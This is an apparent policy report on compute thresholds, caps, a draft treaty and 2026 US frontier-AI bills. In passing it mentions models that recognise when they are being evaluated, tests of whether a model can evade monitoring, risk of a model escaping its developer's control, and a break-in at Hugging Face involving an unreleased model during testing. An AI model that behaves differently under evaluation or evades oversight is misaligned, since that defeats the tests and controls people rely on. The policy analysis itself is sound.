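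The person who started the LessWrong thread is pessimistic about international agreements because of this. Plans for them often assume that governments can monitor every cluster large enough to matter, and the less compute a dangerous model needs, the more clusters that includes. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities take. If the first Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it. That's a fair answer for now, but it also implies that a developer training at exactly the states' threshold could match a model that was at the frontier in June, provided the developer knows the methods.

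### The forecasts of more and more models above the threshold

Most forecasting work on thresholds addresses the opposite problem, that a fixed number will catch too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected the total compute developers would use for training and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. They forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 (both 90% intervals). They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

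Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, projected about ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. It extrapolated from past growth in training compute and in the number of notable models.

The disclosure gives some reason to lower the near-term counts for 10^26. Forecasters start from estimates of the compute used to train existing models, and McCandlish says the public estimates for Claude were too high. If they were too high by a factor of four, every model estimated at between 10^26 and 4 × 10^26 was below the threshold. Leading developers may also have used more of their new chips for experiments or for serving customers than the forecasts assumed. Kumar and Manning's method is vulnerable to this error because they had to assume how developers would divide their compute.

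The counts could still reach the forecast levels, a year or two late. Anthropic spoke only about its own models. Chips keep getting cheaper per operation, and developers keep buying them. Nesov expects the big run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 to take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations.

The forecasts are also compatible with the disclosure because they count models by compute and give little information about how capable each one is. In 2028, a regulator could easily receive reports on a hundred models above 10^26, many of them mediocre, and none on several of the best models because their developers needed less compute. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the mediocre models but also miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

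Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the largest run. They forecast that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest so far would apply to a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. That steadiness would suit an agency with a small staff, but the rule would make the problem of efficient models worse. If Anthropic or a rival completed a run of 1.5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26, leaving most of the 2026 Claude models even further below it. Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run in the world, which its developer would probably keep secret.

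### A threshold of 10^25, and Sacks's objection

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. McCandlish says that Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. The company's draft federal bill combines the lower figure with a test of the developer's revenue or spending.

On Kumar and Manning's forecast, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 roughly doubles the number of models covered by the end of 2028, a moderate added burden for a filing rule. The lower threshold would help only temporarily, however. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 will take less than 10^25 after about 15 months. If it improves 2.8-fold a year, that will take a little over two years.

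The technology investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized the draft on 17 October. He asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He wrote that some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

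Sacks has a good point if we consider only the number. By Clark's estimate, a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $10 million, which many startups can raise. The threshold would also cover models no longer considered advanced, such as Meta's largest Llama 3 model from 2024.

The draft addresses this with its second test, which is financial. A startup with a 10^25 model and $20 million in revenue would exceed the compute threshold but not a financial threshold anywhere near California's $500 million. A startup that had spent billions on chips might be covered through its spending before it had sold anything, but it is hard to see why such a company should count as too small for a safety filing.

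The word "eventually" strengthens Sacks's objection. As training gets cheaper, more companies will pass the compute test, until it excludes almost no one and only the financial test limits who is covered. The companies most likely to be covered by then are established software firms, which have large revenues and might train quite ordinary models above 10^25 for their own products. Sacks's argument therefore applies better to a large accounting-software company than to the startups he mentions. A legislature could address it by basing the financial test on a company's spending on AI development instead of its total revenue, or by letting a company show that its model is far behind the leading ones, as the EU does.

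Anthropic's disclosure partly answered Sacks's question seven weeks after he asked it. Some models trained below 10^26 were at the frontier in 2026, so a rule meant for frontier models needs a lower threshold. McCandlish added that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thinks its training is more efficient and more of its models fall between the two thresholds. This counters the suspicion that Anthropic wrote the rule to burden its competitors. A small company would still have to pay for compliance unless the financial test exempted it.

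### Keeping the number up to date

If any fixed threshold will be outdated within a few years, the law needs a way to change it. The European Commission can change its threshold itself, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change. When signing SB 53, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the department's yearly recommendations are to take account of technical developments and international standards. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power and kept the decision for themselves.

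This takes time, since a law passed in 2027 would by default not take effect until January 2028. At a sixfold gain, legislators who wanted to cover a model that takes 10^26 operations to train in January 2027 would have to set the threshold at 1.7 × 10^25, to allow for progress made before the law took effect.

They would also have to decide what the threshold is for, and people who agree that it should be updated can disagree about whether to raise or lower it. If the aim is to cover every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall every year. After two years at a sixfold annual gain, it would be 2.8 × 10^24. A run of that size costs less than $2 million, and universities would have to file reports. If the aim is to cover only the few leading models, whose abilities nobody has yet seen, the threshold can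 rise as the largest runs grow.

Erben and colleagues had the second aim in mind when they recommended in 2025 that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. The Claude disclosure is strong evidence against that recommendation. If the Commission had followed it, the automatic notification rule would no longer have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and the Commission would have had to notice and designate each one individually.

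### Measuring capability instead

Compute is only a proxy for capability, so one could try to measure capability itself. Kaplan was replying to one such proposal, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In it, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers compare their models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the company's newest models score below 0.8. A developer with better methods gets a lower loss from the same compute, so loss reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations does not capture.

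However, loss ignores everything a model learns after pre-training. Kaplan set OpenAI's figures beside scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of results from many capability tests, where higher is better:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A rule covering every model with a loss below 0.89 would include GPT-4.5 but miss o3, which scores 12 points higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140. Companies also measure loss on different text, so a regulator could not compare losses across companies without a shared test set. Radar Digital notes that the AECI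 comparison also has a weakness, because the models were tested under different settings.

Kaplan would rather measure the finished model. He favours general capability scores, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking how much AI contributes to developing its successors, with independent auditors working inside the companies. These measures would have identified the efficient Claude models as advanced, however much compute their training used.

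A threshold based on test results gives up the early warning that compute provides, because a developer may use a finished model internally for weeks before anyone tests it. Test results are also easier to distort. Kaplan himself notes that newer models more often recognise when they are being evaluated, which makes their good behaviour in tests harder to interpret. Outside assessors also depend on the access that developers give them. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative.

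A legislature could still use both measures in sequence, as Heim and Koessler recommended, and use the tests to cover models that the compute threshold missed. A cap is harder to combine with capability tests, because the government has to decide whether to prevent a model's creation before there is a model to test.

### Covering the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that the law should apply to companies rather than to individual models. It would cover companies based on a feature of the business, such as spending a billion dollars a year on AI research and development. A covered company's duties would apply to all its advanced work, including models it never sells.

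This fits the Anthropic and OpenAI cases well because it would cover both companies without anyone having to determine how many operations a particular model took. A law written this way could make an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face reportable whichever model was responsible. A company also could not avoid coverage by dividing its work among smaller models. At Clark's prices, a billion dollars buys about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, enough for 15 models of 9 × 10^25 each, none of which would be a frontier model under SB 53.

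The financial test also has loopholes. A company might classify its AI spending as something else or put a research group into an affiliate, and foreign companies' accounts may be hard to check. The test would also cover a large firm that spent a billion dollars on systems that recommend videos or steer cars, even though the rules were written for something different. Adding a modest compute threshold would exclude such a firm, and Anthropic's draft proposes roughly that combination.

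The more serious limitation is that a rule based on size covers the companies where a dangerous ability is likely to appear first, but misses others that gain the ability as it spreads. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, an ability that costs one of these companies $69 million in compute would cost anyone with the same methods about $2 million two years later. Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would not cover most of the companies able to pay that.

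How much this matters depends on the expected source of harm. If the main danger is that the leading companies lose control of new systems, or use them to speed up research that nobody outside can see, then the rules should cover those few large companies, and the compute used for each model matters little. If the danger is that many small groups will be able to build something that helps them make a weapon, covering the large companies gives governments perhaps a year or two to learn what the leading models can do and prepare defences. Regulators could lower a compute threshold for a while as the dangerous ability comes to require less compute, but it would then cover thousands of harmless projects along with the few that matter.

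## Proposals for hard limits: a draft treaty and the bills in Congress

From January 2027, a large developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations will have to file documents in New York and Illinois. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of that amount. Scher, Abecassis and their coauthors, who work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely. They think that could take decades.

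The idea of a worldwide cap is older than the draft treaty. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute and negotiating an international agency to enforce the ban. In Congress, most of the bills from 2026 would instead let developers train models of any size and give officials the power to intervene later.

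### Thresholds, chips and research in the draft treaty

Under the treaty, anyone could train a model with fewer than 10^22 operations without telling the authorities. A run at that limit costs about $7,000 at the prices Clark assumed in 2024.

For a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer's government would have to report the run to the treaty's technical body before it started, and provide an estimate of the compute and access to the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China, working at the data centre, would have to approve the run in writing and check that the code used only techniques from an approved list. Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Scher and colleagues call 10^22 the "Monitored Threshold", but in this report's terms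 it is a licensing threshold, because either government could refuse the run.

The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, unless the United States or China vetoed them. The limit is low even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the leading models that year, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and the model in the earlier examples, at 4.8 × 10^25 operations, would take 48 times the limit.

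Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the limit by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so no government could recall those. The draft lets people keep using the existing models but bans training them further with more than 10^23 operations. This second limit matters a great deal because OpenAI's o1 and o3 gained most of their advantage over GPT-4o after pre-training.

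The draft also specifies how to count operations at different numerical precisions, which the US state laws leave open. It counts operations either as performed or converted to 16-bit arithmetic, whichever gives the higher total, so a developer cannot lower its count by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

To enforce these limits, each government would have 120 days to find every cluster in its territory with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into a declared facility open to inspectors. It would then register the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until they were destroyed under supervision. Biden's 2023 order required only reports,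 and only on clusters of about 50,000 H100s or more.

Scher and colleagues chose the figure of 16 so that the owner of unregistered chips could do only limited training with them. In 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s running at full speed perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Reaching 10^24 would take them two years, or five at a more realistic 40% efficiency.

This calculation holds only while training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, so the size of the cluster that governments must watch shrinks at the same rate. After three years, a dangerous run that once needed 16 H100s would need less than one. Governments would then have to inspect individual computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They therefore want to restrict research that could lead to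 superintelligence or undermine the inspections, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This looks like the weakest part of the plan. Research is harder to inspect than chips, because a researcher can test a new training method on hardware too small to register and keep the results private. The small number of experts is also less reassuring than it was in 2025. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models as solving complex problems independently and writing their own internal code. The treaty would let existing models keep running, and a dozen people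 with access to such a model might do research that once took a much larger team.

### Three developers under three rules

The draft treaty combines a cap with several other controls. To see what a cap does by itself, suppose three developers plan training runs of 4 × 10^25, 2 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, which would cost about $28 million, $139 million and $694 million at Clark's prices. A country sets a threshold at 10^26 operations and has to decide how to treat runs above it.

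| Planned run | Reporting threshold | Licensing threshold | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | Trains without filing | Trains without applying | Trains as planned |
| 2 × 10^26 | Files, then trains as planned | Applies, and trains only if the regulator agrees | Must halve the run or cancel it |
| 10^27 | Files, then trains as planned | Applies, and trains only if the regulator agrees | Must cut the run by 90% or cancel it |

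Under a reporting threshold, the regulator learns about two of the runs, and all three go ahead. The filings might lead the regulator to ask the largest developer about its security, but the developer could proceed with its run before those discussions finished.

A licence allows the regulator to treat the two larger runs differently. The regulator could approve the run of 2 × 10^26 and tell the third developer to improve its security before starting. It could also refuse the smaller of the two and approve the larger, if the larger run's developer had a better safety record. The result depends on the regulator's judgement, which may be poor or open to lobbying.

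A cap leaves no such discretion. Both larger developers must limit their runs to 10^26, whatever their safety records. The developer with the smallest run changes nothing but has a commercial reason to support the cap, because the largest rival run falls from 25 times the size of its own to 2.5 times. The developer planning 10^27 has the strongest reason to oppose it.

The faster training methods improve, the less time the cap holds back the two larger developers. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues assume, a run at the cap would match the cancelled 2 × 10^26 run in about eight months and the cancelled 10^27 run in just over two years. At a sixfold gain, the delays would be about five months and 15 months. A fixed cap on training compute is therefore better understood as a delay than as a limit on what models can do.

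### Smaller runs and compute spent in use

A cap on each run also doesn't limit how many runs a developer can do. The third developer has enough compute for 10^27 operations, so it could train ten models at the limit. Together these would not match one model trained with 10^27 operations, but the developer could specialise them in different subjects, or use them as full-sized experiments to find better training methods. The cap might therefore increase spending on such methods, which would weaken the cap.

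A legislature can close part of this gap by adding up all the training that goes into one model, as the EU does. A developer could then not evade the limit by splitting a model's training into several runs, though it could still train several separate models.

The MIRI draft sets its limits per run, so on a literal reading a developer could put an existing model through 20 rounds of further training at 9 × 10^22 operations each, adding 1.8 × 10^24 in total, far more than the draft allows in a single run. However, the draft's lower threshold would require written approval for each round from American and Chinese inspectors, who would presumably notice the pattern. A cap without a licensing threshold beneath it would lack this protection.

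The third developer could also use its remaining compute to run a model. If it trained one model at the cap, it would have 9 × 10^26 operations left. A model with 400 billion active parameters uses about 8 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so the remaining operations would be enough to write roughly 1.1 × 10^15 tokens. If an AI agent uses ten million tokens in a day of research, that is enough to run about 300,000 agents for a year. Many of them could work on improving the developer's methods.

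Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that once a model exists whose use could cause catastrophic harm or substantially automate AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how developers train them. Their draft concentrates on training because controls on use would be more invasive. But it would also put the chips in monitored facilities, where inspectors could later enforce limits on use. A national law that only capped training compute would not set up this monitoring.

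### Stockpiled chips and the end of a cap

A common objection to pauses, known as the overhang argument, is that they lead to a sudden jump in capability afterward. Chip makers keep producing chips during a cap and researchers keep finding better methods, so when the cap ends, developers can use all the new chips and methods at once.

Suppose a government caps training runs at 10^26 operations for three years, and the largest run developers can afford starts at that size and grows fourfold each year. When the cap ends, a developer could go straight to a run of 6.4 × 10^27 operations. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the new model would be as capable as one trained with about 1.7 × 10^29 operations using the methods available when the cap began, some 1,700 times the cap. Without the cap, developers would have trained two generations of models in between,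 giving people time to discover problems while the models were weaker.

Supporters of caps reply that the model trained when a cap ends would be no more powerful than the one developers would have built by then anyway. It might be weaker, since a cap gives companies less reason to buy chips for training, though they would still buy them for serving customers. Supporters add that governments could lift the cap gradually. If governments raised it fourfold every six months, it would reach 6.4 × 10^27 in 18 months, and developers would train intermediate models along the way. Safety researchers would also have had three extra years to work, though they could not have studied the larger models that the cap prevented.

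The MIRI draft goes further by restricting research, which would remove much of the jump that comes from better methods. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions only under conditions such as strong controls on misuse and a research field with years of success at making AI systems safe.

All these replies assume that governments end the cap in an orderly way. But a new government might repeal it in a week, or a country might leave the treaty, and then every developer would have a reason to use its chips before the others did. The overhang argument is most convincing in these cases.

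Scher and colleagues discuss a related worry, that if chips remain in existence, a country could break the treaty before others could stop it. A country that expelled its inspectors and seized 50,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations in about seven hours and reach 10^26 in a month. If the treaty required countries to destroy their AI chips and close the supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also deprive people of existing AI systems. They are optimistic that strong inspections and a willingness to act would be enough. But other governments would have only days or weeks to act, so they would have to agree in advance on how to respond.

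### Who would enforce a worldwide cap

A cap in one country mostly slows that country's developers. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China agreed to pause but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would therefore deny AI chips to countries that do not join.

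If a country broke the limits, the others would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. The draft presumes that unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes the threat of punishment more credible, but it also makes a mistake more dangerous. Undeclared runs are hard to detect, and a government acting on ambiguous intelligence could attack a data centre that was only serving customers. Attacking a nuclear power's data centre could be more dangerous than the suspected run.

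Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a pause on broader grounds. In an essay quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), he wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by cautious countries alone would fail, so they propose giving China and the United States the same powers, including a veto over each other's monitored runs. The disagreement about feasibility is therefore largely about whether both governments could become worried enough to accept this, and Scher and colleagues concede that neither was in 2025.

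MIRI cites arms treaties as precedents for its draft treaty. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and made the leading powers scrap dozens of them, and a 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. These treaties show that rival countries can agree on numerical limits and reduce what they already have. But the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the model for the new treaty, is also a precedent for failure, since India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired the bomb. The world has survived those failures, but by MIRI's reasoning it could not survive one superintelligence, so the new treaty would have to work better than the Non-Proliferation Treaty has.

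Scher and colleagues still think the treaty is worth attempting. They would rather limit capability than compute, but nobody can test a model before it exists. They also think that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify great sacrifices to prevent it, which is hard to dispute if the estimate is right. The treaty would delay useful AI systems and give governments intrusive powers over researchers, and these drawbacks look much worse to someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten thousand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that authoritarian governments could abuse those powers, but argue that leaving superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people would threaten freedom more.

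### FRONTIER and its auditors

Congress has considered much milder measures. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers that had trained the most powerful models and had revenue above $500 million to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day. In return, states would have lost the power for three years to regulate how companies build AI models.

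Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the package, as filed, would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. They introduced the part about the most powerful models on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes three tiers of developer, starting at 10^26 operations. "Large" developers would have to register, and only "very large" ones would need an auditor. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts AI spending however a company records it for accounting or tax, which would make it harder for a company to shrink its apparent AI budget by relabelling costs.

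The auditors would have a broader task than those in Illinois, who need only check whether a company followed its own rules. They would assess whether the company's rules and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, and they would have access to unredacted records at any time (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order. *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort* (Kyler, 2026) describes this as a power to halt the deployment of higher-risk models.

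Under FRONTIER, all three developers in the earlier comparison could start training as planned. The 10^26 threshold would cover the two larger ones, and an auditor might find that one of them was taking unacceptable risks. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that the revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Much would therefore depend on what each auditor considered acceptable, and a developer would have reason to look for a lenient one.

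The July version barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered. On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would let states keep stronger protections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

### MONITOR and approval before release

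Senator Adam Schiff's office announced his MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as a full licensing regime in which a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee testing by independent organisations.

The licence applies to release, so a developer could still train a model with 10^27 operations and use it for its own research while waiting for a decision. If the regulator refused, the developer could keep the model but not sell it. A release licence can still discourage very large runs, because a company might hesitate to spend $694 million on a model it might never be allowed to sell, especially if it depends on outside investors. The licence would have much less effect on a company that mainly wanted the model to help design its next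 model.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before release, along with information about its training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could go ahead, so a shortage of staff would let every model through instead of blocking them all as it would under an ordinary licence.

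### The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth

The proposal closest to a cap is the SAFE AI Act, by Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They released an outline on 19 November, followed by a discussion draft. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. It includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

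Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it internally or released it. This would cover the period that MONITOR does not, when only the developer's staff can use the model. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models harmed other people through unintended actions.

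The part of the draft that resembles a cap concerns the speed of AI progress. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models' abilities grow or on the inputs they use to build those models. Training compute is an obvious input, so the Center could limit it without Congress choosing a number. Under the draft's wording, companies specify the limits, which may mean that they propose the first figure. The Center could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated research.

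Unlike a fixed cap, a limit on growth would delay larger training runs without permanently outlawing them. If the Center let each developer increase the compute of its largest run threefold a year, a developer whose last run took 10^26 operations could reach 10^27 after about two years. But the rule would also preserve the leader's advantage, which a fixed cap would shrink. A developer whose last run took 4 × 10^25 operations could train only up to 1.2 × 10^26 the next year, while its larger rival could go to 3 × 10^26. The Center could give every developer the same yearly limit, but that would be a cap that rises over time.

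Limits on capability growth would address the main weakness of a compute cap, since a developer could not get around them with better methods, but they would be harder to apply before training. If the Center allowed a gain of ten points a year on some index of test scores, a developer might not know until after training that its model had gained 15. The Center could then forbid the developer to use or release the model, but somebody could still steal it.

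The Secretary of Commerce would get the emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill was signed. If the president signed it in June 2027, those measures would take effect in December 2028. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem. A new agency needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and hurried standards could be worse than none. But Congress could shorten the wait for duties that require little preparation, such as reporting planned training runs.

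### Anthropic's draft and its higher bar

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill among lawmakers. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. The bill would cover models that large developers train with more than 10^25 operations, so it might cover even the smallest of the three planned runs, but it would rarely allow the government to intervene. To block a model, the government would have to show that harm on the scale of California's definition of catastrophic risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

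Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would periodically examine each company and its frontier models. If they found an imminent risk of this kind, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Blocking the model would require a court order. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June directive against Claude Fable 5 partly supports this, because under the draft's standard, officials would first have had to connect a jailbreak to an imminent disaster.

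The same episode also shows why a developer might want a high legal standard and review by a judge, since a court would make the government produce its evidence. But requiring the danger to be "imminent" is a weakness. An evaluator might find that a model could probably help someone build a biological weapon, with no sign that anyone was trying to. If the government had to wait until the danger was imminent, there could be too little time for a hearing.

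Six weeks later, Amodei published an outline that goes further than the draft. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and the government could block models that fail safety tests. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that the outline would also bar developers, for 60 to 90 days, from using a frontier model to train its successors. This waiting period would not limit the size of any run, so a developer could still train with 10^27 operations if it did so without help from its newest model.

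The four main proposals compare as follows:

| | What it covers | Who can stop a model | Standard | Stage and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Developers above 10^26 operations (July text); audits for the very large | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced July 2026; revised outline in November |
| MONITOR | Advanced models before release | New Commerce regulator | Government approval required | Announced 3 December 2026 |
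| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models before internal use or release | Secretary of Commerce; the testing body can limit growth | Government safety standards; unacceptable danger | Discussion draft; emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | Large developers' models above 10^25 operations | A court | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Circulated to lawmakers by October 2026 |

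### Shutdown powers, charters and a ban

Other members of Congress have proposed controls that apply later in a model's life, or much earlier. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or slowdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day.

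The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million to train, which at Clark's prices means about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If the operator offers the system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so it could fall outside the law during its first months on sale, when its dangers are least familiar. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which began during a test and involved an unreleased model. But Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties.

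Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a framework, not yet introduced as a bill, that would require an AI company worth at least $1 billion to obtain a charter from Congress and renew it every ten years. The framework does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The charter requirement would not depend on compute, so a developer could not avoid it by training more efficiently. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

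The most restrictive proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which Kyler reports would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safeguards. Like the 2023 open letter, the bill would probably need a compute figure to show developers which training runs it covered. The pause would also be national, so it would face the objection from Scher and colleagues that another country would soon catch up.

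A narrower bill by Moran would require developers to report security breaches and other incidents to the Commerce Department. Lawler has proposed federal standards for tracking and controlling AI agents.

None of these proposals is law. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November, and that the House could vote in December on a package combining the bills. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the current Congress ends in early January, when unpassed bills will lapse. Democrats will then control Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto, and AP reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry.

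## Pollution registers: what reporting alone changed in another industry

Nobody has yet measured whether an AI reporting rule changes what developers do. Biden's order was revoked too soon, and the EU and California rules are too new. Pollution reporting has a much longer record. Since the 1980s, governments have required companies to report what they emit without requiring them to emit less, and economists have tried to measure the effect.

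### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1986, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of the toxic chemicals that factories release. The U.S. Code's *Toxic chemical release forms* section requires a factory in a covered industry with at least ten full-time employees to report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. The threshold for making or processing a chemical was 75,000 pounds for the first forms, due in July 1988.

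These thresholds apply to the amount of a chemical that a factory handles. Like the compute used in a training run, that amount is only a rough guide to harm. A factory that processes 30,000 pounds of a solvent must file even if it releases almost none of it, while one that processes 20,000 pounds need not file even if it lets half evaporate.

The form covers the harm more directly, because the factory states how much of each chemical it released into the air, water and land during the year and how it treated its waste. A senior official certifies the answers. The forms are due on 1 July, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes preliminary data for each factory by mid-July, according to EPA's *Basics of TRI Reporting*. The register does not limit any of these releases, though other laws limit some of them.

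EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* reports that more than 21,000 facilities filed for 2023. They managed 34.6 billion pounds of listed chemicals as waste and released or disposed of about 10% of it. Reported releases fell by roughly 40% between 1988 and 1999. EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025) gives a 54% fall from 1998 to 2023, while the economy grew by about three quarters.

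Publication may not account for all of the decline in releases. Nobody had kept comparable national records before the register, so releases may already have been falling. The rule also applied across the whole country at once, so there was no similar group of unaffected factories to compare with.

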